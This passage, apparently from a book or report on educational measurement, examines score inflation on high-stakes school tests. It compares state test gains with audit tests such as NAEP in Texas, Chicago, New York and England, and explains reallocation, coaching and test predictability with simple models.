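The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions. Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly in the 1990s, especially among black and Hispanic students, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas students' gains on NAEP.

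Fourth-grade reading gives the cleanest comparison, because both tests have results for 1994 and 1998. White students gained 0.31 SD on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP, so 58 per cent of their TAAS gain did not carry over to NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49 SD, but students of colour as a whole gained only 0.15 SD on NAEP. Compared with that NAEP gain, about 69 per cent of the largest TAAS gain did not carry over. The NAEP gains were mostly unremarkable, since reading scores were rising at about the same rate across the country. They may also be slightly too high, because Texas excluded a growing share of students with disabilities from NAEP and held more students back a year.

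Racial gaps in Texas narrowed on TAAS, the state's test, but widened slightly on NAEP. In 1998, white fourth graders scored a full SD above black fourth graders in reading on NAEP, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. The gap on TAAS was already smaller in 1994 and shrank substantially, to about half the size of the NAEP gap by 1998. The gap between white and Hispanic students also grew slightly on NAEP while it shrank on TAAS.

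An easy test could produce part of this narrowing without special preparation. Students who already answer nearly every question correctly have little room to improve, so others can catch up on the test even if the difference in knowledge stays the same. Klein and colleagues saw signs of this ceiling in 20 schools where about two-thirds of the students received free or reduced-price lunches. Even there, 9 per cent of students answered 95 per cent of the TAAS mathematics questions correctly, which hardly anyone did on the other tests the researchers gave. But a ceiling also holds down the average gain on TAAS, so it cannot explain why that gain was so much larger than the gain on NAEP.

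The mathematics comparison is weaker because the four-year periods measured on the two tests overlap by only two years. NAEP tested mathematics in 1992 and 1996, while Klein and colleagues measured TAAS gains from 1994, when the programme was fully in place, to 1998. If Texas students began to learn faster after 1994, NAEP covered only half of that better period, and the comparison exaggerates the gap between the tests. Still, fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP, well above the national improvement, which is the best evidence of real progress in Texas. Their TAAS gains were even larger. In eighth-grade mathematics, NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones, while TAAS scores rose steeply.

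Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* counters that students should be expected to improve more on a test built around their own state's curriculum than on a generic one, and that the simple comparison proves little about the quality of TAAS. The title refers to another RAND report of the same year, by David Grissmer and colleagues, which found that Texas students scored higher on NAEP than students from similar backgrounds in other states. The two RAND reports are compatible, because a state can do well on NAEP given its students' backgrounds and still publish gains on its own test that are several times too large.

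The curriculum argument is more serious. Jacob (2007) tested it in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* by comparing results on individual questions in the two tests. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain why scores rose faster on TAAS. Differences in the skills and formats that the tests emphasized did explain it for fourth graders. The critics therefore have a good case in fourth grade, where students seem to have made real but narrow progress on the material that Texas chose to test. These differences did not explain the faster improvement among eighth graders, so something else was raising their scores.

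### Twenty schools with a strange pattern

Klein and colleagues first became suspicious of TAAS while working on something else. In the spring of 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers, and a science test in which students carried out experiments.

Schools that did well on one of these three tests also did well on the others. The correlations between school averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. School averages on TAAS, however, had correlations of only −0.07 to 0.21 with averages on the other tests. In mathematics, where the comparison is most direct, the correlation was 0.02.

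The scores of individual students agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 between TAAS and the other tests. It is odd that school averages agreed less well, because averages normally agree better than individual scores, as good and bad luck cancel out over many students. One possible explanation is that schools had inflated their TAAS scores by very different amounts. Students would then keep roughly the same rank within their own school, but the ranking of schools would differ between tests.

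With only twenty schools, though, an observed correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one as high as about 0.4. That would still be well below the agreement among the other tests, but it would no longer be bizarre. The schools all came from one part of Texas and weren't chosen to represent even that part, so Klein and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about the rest of the state.

### Chicago

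Chicago raised the stakes on its existing multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, in the 1996–97 school year. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Pupils also took a state test, which carried no penalties under the new policy. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used the state test as the audit test. He also had records for individual pupils from several years before the policy, so he could estimate what scores would have been without it.

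By 2000, mathematics scores on the city's test were about 0.3 SD higher than earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds predicted, and reading scores were about 0.2 SD higher. Scores in other large Midwestern cities stayed roughly level over the same years. The gains were largest in eighth grade, where pupils who failed could not go on to high school with their friends. Personal stakes seem to have mattered in the lower grades too. In 1998, mathematics scores rose by 0.144 SD in the three grades with a promotion rule, compared with 0.067 SD in grade five, which had no such rule.

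The state test showed no comparable jump. In grades three and six, scores were already rising before the policy and did not rise faster afterwards. Eighth-grade scores, especially in reading, improved faster from 1996, when the promotion rule first applied to that grade. But after Jacob allowed for earlier trends and compared Chicago with other Illinois cities, he estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state test scores overall. If that estimate is right, nearly all of the policy's effect on city test scores was inflation.

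Jacob is more cautious. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, he points out that Chicago improved by about the same amount on both tests over the decade. The state test results look bad only against their own earlier trend, which may be an unfair baseline because the state test was arguably the more important of the two before 1996. Newspapers published its results every year, and from 1995 Illinois used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the early rise could therefore have been inflation as well. If teachers stopped preparing pupils for the state test once the city's test mattered more, the growth in state scores should have slowed, and a steady rise would mean that pupils were learning more.

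Caution is also needed because the city's test gave more weight to computation and the state's to problem-solving. Illinois replaced its test in 1999, so the audit covers only the first two years of the policy, while gains on the city's test kept growing until 2000. Pupils also seem to have tried harder on the test that counted. Between the mid-1990s and 1998, they improved by 3.6 percentage points on the first fifth of the city's reading questions but by 6.7 points on the last fifth, even after Jacob adjusted for difficulty, which suggests that fewer of them were giving up before the end. Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that cheating accounted for very little of the gains. Chicago's gains on its own test clearly overstated the policy's effect on pupils' general skills, but it is unclear whether the overstatement was a third of the gain or nearly all of it.

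### New York and the comparisons across states

New York had some of the most extreme ratios. In the years up to 2009, its eighth graders gained about seven times as much on the state's test as on NAEP, and its fourth graders about three times as much. These ratios can be very unstable when the NAEP gain is small. Suppose a state gains 0.42 SD on its own test and 0.06 SD on NAEP, a ratio of seven. A sampling error of 0.045 SD in the NAEP gain, which is typical over two years, could put the ratio anywhere from 4 to 28. The share of the state gain that does not generalize to NAEP is more stable. In this example it is 86 per cent, and the same error would keep it between 75 and 96 per cent.

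Jacob's 2007 paper also compared trends in several other states and found considerable inflation, including in states with different testing systems, which makes it hard to attribute the inflation to the design of any one test. Gains on state tests were roughly double those on NAEP, so about half of the improvement carried over to NAEP. A later Education Next article cites Bruce Fuller and colleagues, who documented a growing disparity between state results and NAEP after the No Child Left Behind Act. Some of that disparity may not be real, because states kept changing their tests and their definitions of proficiency.

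For 2009 to 2024, reardon and colleagues found a two-year gap of about 0.05 SD. This estimate is more trustworthy because they left out years in which a state changed its test. In Texas, the fourth-grade reading gap grew two to three times as fast. In Kentucky between 1992 and 1994, it grew about fifteen times as fast. Even 0.05 SD every two years would add up to a quarter of an SD after ten years, although many states replace their tests before then.

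It is uncertain why the recent figure is so much lower. Researchers picked Kentucky and Texas partly because their gains looked too large to be believed, so an average over many states was bound to be smaller. Kentucky's test was also new in 1992, and Jacob notes that scores usually rise sharply in a test's second year, once teachers and students know what to expect. The new comparison leaves out the change in scores from one test to the next, but it can still include the years just after a state switches tests. Pressure on schools also eased in many states after 2015, which may have reduced inflation.

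Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, still recommend checking any improvement on a state test against NAEP or another test with lower stakes. Officials cannot use a small average gap to judge whether their own state's latest gain is genuine, because the gap in any single state could be much larger or absent.

### England's primary schools

England had a similar dispute over its national tests for 11-year-olds, which newspapers used to rank primary schools. Between 1995 and 2000, the share of pupils who reached the expected level in English rose from about half to three-quarters, and mathematics results improved by a similar amount. In *Are Standards Rising in English Primary Schools?* (2004), Peter Tymms of Durham University compared the official results with several independent sets of test scores and concluded that the official figures exaggerated the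 improvement, above all in reading.

The Statistics Commission, an independent watchdog for official figures, then reviewed the evidence in *Measuring Standards in English Primary Schools* (2005). It agreed that the test results substantially overstated the rise in standards between 1995 and 2000, but accepted that standards had risen to some extent. The finding is useful because England had a different curriculum, a different style of test and no NAEP. But it is less precise than the American comparisons because the headline figure was a pass rate, and officials had to set a new pass mark for each year's questions. If they set it slightly too low several years running, many more pupils would pass without knowing more, even if no one taught to the test.

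### Which schools and students are most affected

One might expect inflation to be worst for disadvantaged students, because teachers in low-scoring schools have the strongest reason to concentrate on the test. The Texas results fit this. In fourth-grade reading, gains on TAAS exceeded gains on NAEP by 0.18 SD for white students and by as much as 0.34 SD for the group with the largest TAAS gain. Klein and colleagues also cite a survey in which teachers at low-performing Texas schools reported preparing students for the test more often than teachers elsewhere did.

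Evidence from the 20 Texas schools suggests the same, though less clearly. On the three tests that carried no stakes, schools with more poor students had much lower average scores, with correlations of −0.66 to −0.76 between a school's average and its share of students in the lunch programme. This normal pattern almost vanished on TAAS, where the correlations were −0.21 in reading and 0.13 in mathematics. The poorest and richest schools both tended to do better in mathematics than those in between. Heavy preparation in the poorest schools would explain their unexpectedly good results, but an easy test on which students at richer schools could not pull ahead would also partly explain them.

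Evidence from Chicago, however, suggests that the larger gains in weak schools were not purely inflation. The city's weakest schools did gain more on its high-stakes test. In sixth-grade mathematics, for example, pupils in schools where fewer than 20 per cent had met national reading norms gained 0.159 SD more than similar pupils in schools where over 40 per cent had. But on the state's low-stakes test, the weakest schools' scores showed no significant change from their earlier trends, while scores in the strongest schools fell by 0.14 SD in reading and 0.13 SD in mathematics. Pure inflation on the high-stakes test should not have given the weakest schools this relative advantage on the low-stakes one.

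Jacob measured Chicago schools' gains on the city's test against the spread of individual pupils' scores, but measured changes on the state test against the spread of school averages, which is much narrower. A change of 0.14 SD on the second scale is therefore smaller than it looks, and subtracting one set of figures from the other would not show which schools had more inflation. Results on individual questions in the city's test support the view that some of the learning in low-achieving schools was real. These schools improved on computation and also on the harder problem-solving and data questions, where high-achieving schools made little or no progress.

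Ho and Polikoff conclude that accountability tends to improve achievement most in the lowest-performing schools. An unusually large gain at a poor school may therefore contain both more real learning and more inflation, and we cannot tell the proportions from its size.

Differences between individual schools may matter more than differences between rich and poor ones. In the 1991 district study, the gap varied widely between schools, although all of them faced the same tests and broadly similar pressure. Ho and Polikoff similarly report that the teachers who appear most effective on a high-stakes test are only somewhat more likely than others to appear effective on a low-stakes one. Much of that disagreement is noise, because estimates for the same teachers also change a good deal from year to year. Even so, a list of the most improved schools or the best teachers could look very different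 if officials based it on an audit test.

The table shows the main comparisons. Where a study gives only the ratio between the two gains, the last column is calculated from that ratio.

| Place and years | Subject or grade | Gain on high-stakes test | Gain on audit test | Share that did not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 1992–94 | Grade 4 reading | About 0.75 SD | None | All |
| Kentucky, 1992–96 | Mathematics | About 4 times NAEP gain | Some | About 75% |
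| Texas, 1994–98 | Grade 4 reading | 0.31 to 0.49 SD | 0.13 to 0.15 SD | 58% to 69% |
| Chicago, from 1997 | Mathematics and reading | 0.3 and 0.2 SD above prediction by 2000 | None above trend by 1998 | Disputed |
| New York, to 2009 | Grade 8 | About 7 times NAEP gain | Some | About 86% |
| New York, to 2009 | Grade 4 | About 3 times NAEP gain | Some | About 67% |
| Several states (Jacob, 2007) | Various | About twice NAEP gain | Some | About 50% |
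| Many states, 2009–24 | Mathematics and reading | 0.05 SD more than NAEP per two years | Varies | Varies |
| England, 1995–2000 | English, age 11 | Pass rate up from about 50% to 75% | Smaller rise | Substantial, no agreed figure |

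## How teaching to the test raises scores without raising learning to match

Teachers can raise scores in many ways, most of which break no rules. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) identified seven ways teachers respond to high-stakes tests. Teachers may spend more time teaching, work harder in the time they have, or find better ways to teach. They may also reallocate time towards what the test covers, align their lessons with official standards, coach students on incidental features of the test, or cheat.

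Supporters of test-based accountability hope it will lead to more teaching time, harder work and better methods. Koretz expects all three to produce real learning, at least up to a point, while cheating produces none. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to judge, because each can help students learn or only raise their scores. Alignment is a kind of reallocation, since a teacher who follows the standards more closely has to take the time from something else. Blazar and Pollard (2017) point out in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* that alignment might improve lessons or steer them towards the superficial and procedural knowledge that many tests measure.

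People call both reallocation and coaching "teaching to the test", but they inflate scores differently. Under reallocation, students learn the tested topics, but their scores overstate how well they know the whole subject because the test covers only part of it. Coached students have not fully learned even the tested topics.

### Reallocation and the weights model

Inflation comes from reallocating time within a subject, for example when teachers drop a branch of geometry that never appears on the test. Taking time from other subjects for mathematics does not in itself inflate mathematics scores. Reallocation within a subject can still help students, whatever the teacher's motive, if a teacher who has been spending weeks on a minor topic replaces it with a more important one.

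Koretz and his co-authors use two kinds of weight to separate the good cases from the bad. They treat a test as a bundle of elements, which include every skill or feature that affects how well students do. An element's test weight is how strongly the score responds to performance on it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. In any one year, many skills with substantial inference weights have a test weight of zero.

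In the simplest version of this idea, both sets of weights add up to 1 and the effects of different skills add together. Let w be a skill's test weight, v its inference weight and Δ the change in students' mastery of it. Summing over all the skills in the domain gives:

score gain = Σ wΔ

true gain = Σ vΔ

inflation from reallocation = Σ (w − v)Δ

Suppose a subject has four equally important topics, A to D, so each has an inference weight of 0.25. The test covers only A and B and gives each a weight of 0.5. Teachers move time from C and D to A and B. Students improve by 0.4 SD on A and B and slip by 0.1 SD on C and D.

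| Topic | w | v | Δ | wΔ | vΔ | (w − v)Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.4 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B (tested) | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.4 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C (untested) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| D (untested) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The score rises by 0.40 SD and mastery of the subject by 0.15 SD, so 0.25 SD of the gain is inflation. (This treats an SD as the same size for every topic and for the test as a whole, which is only roughly true of real tests.) If students had held steady on C and D instead of getting worse, the score would still have overstated their progress by 0.20 SD. Scores are inflated whenever the tested topics improve faster than the rest, even if no topic is neglected.

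The formula also shows that teaching causes no inflation if it improves every topic by the same amount. The differences between w and v then cancel out, because both sets of weights add up to 1. In that case, a narrow test can measure progress in the whole subject quite well, as many tests presumably did when little depended on them.

A broader test reduces inflation but doesn't eliminate it. If learning changes by one amount in all the tested topics and by another in all the untested ones, and the test weights its topics in proportion to their importance, inflation equals the untested share of the subject times the difference between the two changes. In the example, half the subject is untested and the changes differ by 0.5 SD, so inflation is 0.25 SD. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes a hypothetical test that covers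 three-quarters of its subject. With the same changes in learning, inflation on that test would be 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13 SD. The council thinks the missing quarter would typically contain the more demanding material, which is harder to write good questions for.

### Whose conclusion the weights describe

We can work out the test weights from the test, but somebody has to choose the inference weights. For someone who cares only about topics A and B, and so gives C and D no weight, the whole gain of 0.40 SD is real.

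Koretz argues against treating a state's published standards as the whole domain. He gives the example of an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires young people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. Before most states adopted the shared Common Core standards, the three places could have quite different lists of what students should learn in mathematics. The employer would still expect the same mathematical competence from everyone, and would want to know whether recruits could use what they had learned in the forms it took at work. This is a good argument, but it leaves vague how much each part of the domain should count, since employers in different trades need different things. So a critic can fairly ask a researcher who finds inflation to say which conclusion the scores are supposed to support.

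Reallocation could inflate scores even if the standards described exactly what students should learn, because tests do not cover the standards evenly. Ho and Polikoff describe a 2011 analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and tests in mathematics, science and English. The tests routinely gave some content more emphasis than the standards did and other content less, and they required less demanding kinds of thinking. In some cases, 20 to 25 per cent of a test's content was not in the standards for that grade. Some parts of the standards went untested year after year. Studies from 2005 and 2010 that used a different method generally found closer matches between standards and tests, but researchers have no agreed way to compare results from different methods.

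Test-makers do not always intend the weight their tests give to each standard. New York's eighth-grade algebra standards in 2005 included finding the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, and understanding that numerical information can be represented in arithmetic, algebra or graphs. The state did not rank one above the other, but the first four years of the test had six questions on the angles and none on the different representations. A teacher who studied past tests would reasonably have concluded that the second standard was a lower priority. By contrast, PARCC, one of two groups of states that developed tests for the Common Core, openly sorted the standards into major, supporting and additional ones, so a teacher who followed its ranking would at least have been following a deliberate judgement about what matters.

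### Why rewards shift effort

Teachers who are rewarded for test scores could raise them by working harder at everything, but they often don't. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a general explanation in 1991, using a model of an employee who has several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, applies this to schools and concludes that incentives work badly when employees can easily take unobserved actions that improve their measured performance but not their true performance.

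A small version of the model has a teacher who divides effort between tested material, t, and untested material, u. Both kinds of effort are tiring, and the total cost to the teacher is:

cost = ½t² + ½u² + 0.5tu

The last term is the cost interaction. It means that the more work a teacher puts into one kind of material, the more tiring each extra unit of work on the other becomes. Suppose that the teacher values every unit of effort on either kind of material at a, out of professional pride or concern for the students. Officials then add a reward of b for every unit of effort on tested material, because that is the only kind that shows up in scores. The teacher keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

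t + 0.5u = a + b

u + 0.5t = a

Solving the two equations gives:

t = 0.67a + 1.33b

u = 0.67a − 0.67b

Without a reward, the teacher puts equal effort into tested and untested material. Each unit of reward raises effort on tested material by 1.33 and lowers effort on untested material by 0.67, even without any instruction to neglect it. When the reward b equals a, effort on untested material reaches zero.

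The reward makes the teacher work harder, raising total effort by 0.67b. If learning is proportional to effort and the two halves of the subject are equally important, average learning across the subject rises by half of that, or 0.33b. The test score reflects only the tested half, so it rises by 1.33b. Three-quarters of the score gain is inflation, even though students are better off. They would be worse off only if the untested half mattered more than twice as much as the tested half, because they gain two units of tested learning for each untested unit they lose.

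These results depend on the cost interaction. If it were zero, the reward would raise tested effort by b and leave untested effort unchanged. Scores would still overstate progress by a factor of two, but students would lose nothing. If the interaction were −0.5, so that work on one kind of material made work on the other easier, untested effort would rise by 0.67b. This might happen when the test covers something the rest of the subject builds on, such as fluent reading. But if the school day is full, every extra hour on tested topics takes an hour from the others, and the trade-off is harsher than in the model.

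The model also assumes that teachers know what will be on the test, that effort turns into learning at the same rate everywhere, and that luck doesn't affect scores. It leaves out teachers who believe the test covers the right things and those who ignore the reward. Its exact numbers are therefore not estimates for real schools. But the central result depends on little more than limited effort and a measure that leaves something out, and every school has both.

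Officials cannot reward the untested work as well, because they have no measure of it. They can measure more of the work, or they can weaken the reward, which reduces both the distortion and the extra effort.

### When teaching to the test is the better choice

Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that it is sometimes sensible to tell teachers and students exactly what a test will cover. He compared test questions with police checks on speeding drivers. If the police are few and keep their positions secret, drivers may decide the risk of a fine is too small to matter and speed everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers will at least slow down on those roads.

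To put the same reasoning in numbers, suppose a test covers two topics out of four, and a student gains 10 points of benefit for each tested topic they learn. If the tested topics are secret, each topic has an even chance of appearing, so learning one brings an average benefit of 5 points. If learning a topic takes 3 points of effort, the student will learn all four for a secret test, but only two if the tested topics are announced. If it takes 7 points of effort, the student will learn nothing for a secret test, but will still learn the two announced topics.

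Announcing the test's content is therefore better for students who find learning hard, and keeping it secret is better for those who find it easy. The first group's scores will still be inflated if anyone reads them as a measure of the whole subject, since a student could get full marks while knowing half of it. But an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the decision about what to teach was bad. On a basic-skills test for struggling students, inflation may well be justified if it avoids something worse.

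In this argument, the size of the reward is fixed. With a reward of more than 14 points, even the struggling student in the example would learn all four topics for a secret test. The argument is also about which topics to announce, so it does not support coaching on question formats, which would not teach the student even the announced topics.

### Coaching

Koretz illustrates coaching with Pythagoras's theorem, which states that in a right-angled triangle the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. A student who understands it can find any side from the other two. But question-writers like whole-number answers, and only certain combinations of sides, called Pythagorean triples, produce them. The best known is 3, 4 and 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. A preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested that students memorize the most common triples.

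A student who has memorized 3, 4 and 5 as the sides of a right triangle can see shorter sides of 6 and 8, notice that both numbers have doubled, and answer 10 without understanding the Pythagorean theorem. If the shorter sides are 4 and 6, the same student can't work out the answer, which is about 7.2. Suppose that 40 per cent of a class understand the theorem and half of the others have learned the trick. If the test question uses a multiple of 3, 4 and 5, 70 per cent of the class will answer correctly, which overstates the share who understand the theorem by 30 percentage points.

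Other forms of coaching include teaching students to eliminate unlikely answers to multiple-choice questions and to write what a scoring guide rewards. They all exploit features that test-makers chose for convenience and that don't matter to the subject. In the weights model, such features have a nonzero test weight but an inference weight of zero.

To include coaching in the earlier example, suppose that it raises performance on the questions about A and B by a further 0.1 SD without any gain in understanding. The score gain is now 0.50 SD. The true gain is still 0.15 SD, so inflation has risen from 0.25 to 0.35 SD, or 70 per cent of the score gain. If c is the false improvement on each skill, the full formula is:

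inflation = Σ (w − v)Δ + Σ wc

The gain an audit test shows depends on how it differs from the high-stakes test. An audit test that covered only A and B, but asked about them in unfamiliar ways, would show a gain of 0.40 SD, revealing only the inflation due to coaching. One that covered all four topics in the old style would show 0.20 SD, because the tricks would still work on half its questions. Only an audit test that covered all four topics in unfamiliar ways would show the true gain of 0.15 SD.

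In the 1991 district study, if the researchers matched the content of their new test to the district's Test B as closely as they intended, omitted topics cannot explain why pupils did so much worse on the new test in mathematics. In that case, the pupils must have depended heavily on the style of question they had practised. The gap was also as large as the one between Test B and the older Test C, which differed from Test B in content as well as style. Coaching, in the broad sense of practice tied to one style of question, may therefore have mattered more than reallocation in this district, but one district is not enough to show which matters more in general.

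Some coaching makes scores more accurate. If a test's format is so strange that students who know the material get the answers wrong, a little practice makes their later scores a better measure of what they know. The gain from the first scores to the later ones is still inflated, because the practice hasn't taught them any more of the material. The first year of a new test is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress.

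Coaching does not always make a test useless, either. Neal cites the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to compare applicants for postgraduate study. Applicants spend much time and money on test-taking strategies that probably teach them little. But if able applicants learn these strategies at least as easily as others, the scores can still rank people correctly. Universities want only the ranking, and each applicant spends this time and money once. School tests are supposed to make teachers teach well all year, so time spent on tricks defeats their purpose, and that time is lost again with every class.

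Rankings of schools or teachers could also stay accurate if scores were inflated equally everywhere, but Koretz reports that inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of students and schools.

### How predictable tests are

Coaching on triples works only if the next test is likely to use them. Koretz says teachers need three things to inflate scores: a test whose content or style is predictable, some awareness of the pattern, and a method that exploits it.

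In 2013 Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz published a study of how predictable the mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts were from 2006 to 2008. They found patterns at every stage where test-makers narrow a subject down to a set of questions. According to Koretz's summary, New York's eighth-grade tests covered only 58 per cent of the state's standards over the three years, while those in Massachusetts covered 90 per cent. Even tests with high coverage can concentrate their marks on a few standards. A single standard supplied at least 15 per cent of the points on the Massachusetts tenth-grade test each time.

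Questions on the same standard were also often alike. One of the two standards most often tested on New York's eighth-grade test required students to apply percentages to tax, interest, sale prices, tips and several other things. It was the subject of 12 questions in five years. In 11 of them, students had to calculate a given percentage of a given amount, and sometimes add the result to the original amount or subtract it. The other question asked for the size of a percentage change. A teacher could train students to recognize the two usual versions by words such as "total" and "new".

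New York's seventh-graders had to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Four of the five questions on this skill in the first four years listed four numbers and asked for the largest. Students could answer them without knowing what an exponent is, by picking the number with the largest exponent and breaking any tie by the largest figure in front. A student who knew only this rule could not say whether 7 × 10⁴ is larger than 65,000.

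Some questions were almost copies of each other. In one group of questions, students had to name the instrument that measures mass, and they could have learned to choose "scale" whenever they saw "measure" and "mass". Koretz chose these examples because they were striking, and he notes that most questions are less alike. The examples show that coaching would have been easy, but they don't show whether teachers did it.

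### Why test-makers repeat themselves

Tests reuse similar questions partly because adapting a question that has worked is cheaper and quicker than inventing a new one. Officials also worry about unexpected kinds of questions, which can bring furious protests from parents and teachers. Koretz has sat in meetings about new state tests where this worry was prominent.

Tests also resemble earlier ones for a technical reason, which is that scores must be comparable from one year to the next. Suppose a state wrote all new questions every year and scores rose in 2012. Neal points out that nobody could tell whether the students were better or the questions easier. Test-makers therefore link the two years' tests using questions whose difficulty they already know. They either reuse questions from the previous test or try out new ones on students beforehand. In many modern systems, a year's test repeats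 20 per cent or more of the previous year's questions. Experts advise making the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test. This makes the comparison more accurate, but it also makes last year's test a better guide to this year's.

A teacher who obtained the old paper could drill students on the answers. If a fifth of the questions were repeated, and drilling took students from getting half of those right to getting all of them right, the raw score would rise by 10 percentage points. Drilling could also distort the linking, because test-makers use the repeated questions to judge whether students have improved. If students do much better on those questions because of drilling, but no better on the new ones, the linking will make the students look stronger and the new questions look harder than last year's. Students will then get credit on the whole test for an improvement they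 made only on the questions they had practised.

Neal's argument is about teachers' incentives, and it applies more in some places than in others. In the years that Koretz describes, New York published all its questions after using them once, so nobody would have expected the same question to appear again. In the 1991 district, pupils did as well on a parallel form with new questions as on the form their schools had used. Similar questions are probably a more common source of inflation than identical ones.

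The way test-makers screen questions encourages this similarity. Most use item response theory, a family of statistical models in which a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on stable traits of the student and the question. If Suzy's achievement is higher than Joe's, she should be more likely to answer any given question correctly, whatever its style. Test-makers try out questions and tend to keep those that fit this pattern. Neal argues that once writers find a format that passes, they have good reason to keep using it, because their next question is more likely to pass too. The detailed guidelines that help writers tie questions to the standards also make the questions more uniform.

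Some organizations have deliberately made test questions more uniform. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test-maker, has worked on models that can generate interchangeable questions, equal in content and difficulty. Smarter Balanced, the other group of states that wrote Common Core tests, gave its writers task models to keep questions consistent from year to year. These methods reduce random error in the scores. But when teachers are under pressure to raise scores, the methods can increase bias, because they help teachers prepare students for the test rather than the subject. Koretz complains that the field has studied the benefits of similar questions at length and largely ignored the drawbacks, and so produces estimates of achievement that are more precise but often badly misleading. Designers of new tests have to work out how much they can vary the questions while keeping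 scores comparable between years.

### Evidence from scores

If teachers exploit predictable tests, students should do best on the material that has been tested most often. Jennings and Bearak (2014) examined students' results on individual state test questions and found that students did better on standards that had carried heavy weight in earlier years, a finding Koretz also notes. Reallocation should produce this pattern. This evidence is more direct than a comparison with NAEP because it connects higher scores to information that teachers had.

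The result has other possible explanations, though. Test-makers may return to certain standards because they are central to the subject, and teachers would spend more time on central topics even without a test. Frequently tested standards may also be the easiest to write good questions for. The finding fits well with teachers following the test, but it does not prove that they did or show how much of any state's gains came from their doing so.

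In a 2004 study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, which Koretz cites, people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions with similar content that looked less alike. This is evidence that familiarity with a question's style can raise scores even when the content stays much the same. Koretz warns that researchers have not explored such effects much.

According to the National Research Council, average scores on a new test tend to rise for the first three or four years of its use and then level off. Growing familiarity with the test would explain this. Better teaching could also explain the rise, but it would not explain why pupils in the 1991 district did worse on their old test after schools stopped using it.

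### What teachers report

Surveys strongly suggest that teachers change what they do in response to tests. Hamilton, Stecher and Yuan reviewed the research in 2008 and called this its one consistent finding. Some changes were good, such as extra teaching for weak students and better coordination of the curriculum between grades. Others were more worrying, such as moving time to tested topics and practising particular styles of question. Koretz lists studies from 1989 onwards in which teachers reported playing down or leaving out untested content. There is less evidence on coaching, because few researchers have asked about the details of a specific test, and many have grouped coaching with other test preparation.

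In a survey of Kentucky teachers, Koretz and colleagues found that they used both broad changes in teaching and focused test preparation. The survey also asked how much each of seven factors had contributed to the early gains at the teachers' own schools. The National Research Council reports that over half thought increased familiarity with the state test had contributed a great deal, and over half said the same of practice tests and preparation materials. Only 16 per cent said so of broad improvements in knowledge and skill. A survey in Maryland produced very similar results.

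Teachers cannot measure what caused their students' scores to rise, so these answers are opinions. But the teachers had good reason to give a more flattering explanation, since the state was paying rewards for the gains. Their answers also agree with the NAEP results, which showed no improvement in fourth-grade reading over the same years. Familiarity with the test may include some harmless adjustment to its very unusual format, which would make the early gains misleading even without bad teaching. Most principals found the programme burdensome, but most also said that its benefits at least balanced the burden.

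Surveys are a less reliable way to measure how much test preparation goes on. In ordinary questionnaires, teachers tend to say that their lessons follow the state standards closely. Ho and Polikoff report that the match looks much weaker when researchers ask teachers which topics they taught and then compare the answers with the standards. Classroom observers also often see less of what the standards intend than teachers believe they are providing. If teachers can misjudge this, they may also misjudge how much they coach, especially since many would regard coaching as normal revision.

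More concrete survey questions may help. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains*, piloted several kinds. The most promising kind showed teachers test questions, some from the high-stakes test they were preparing for and some from other tests. Teachers who are unsure whether a lesson counts as coaching can usually tell whether their class has practised questions like the one shown.

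## Cheating, excluding students and working to the pass mark

Reported results can improve even when teaching hardly changes. Staff may alter students' answers or mark them generously. Schools may keep weak students out of the figures or give extra attention to students who are close to passing. State officials may lower the pass mark. These practices distort different figures, as the table shows.

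| Practice | Individual scores | Group average | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering answers | False | Raised | Raised |
| Generous marking just below the pass mark | False by a few points | Barely raised | Raised |
| Leaving weak students out | Unaffected | Raised | Raised |
| Concentrating on students near the pass mark | May reflect real learning | Little changed | Raised |
| Lowering the cut score | Unaffected | Unaffected | Raised |

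Altered answers and generous marking are score inflation in the strict sense, because they give students scores higher than their knowledge justifies. Excluding students and working to the pass mark need not make any student's score wrong, but they mislead people who treat an average or a pass rate as a measure of what all students know.

### Altered answers in Chicago

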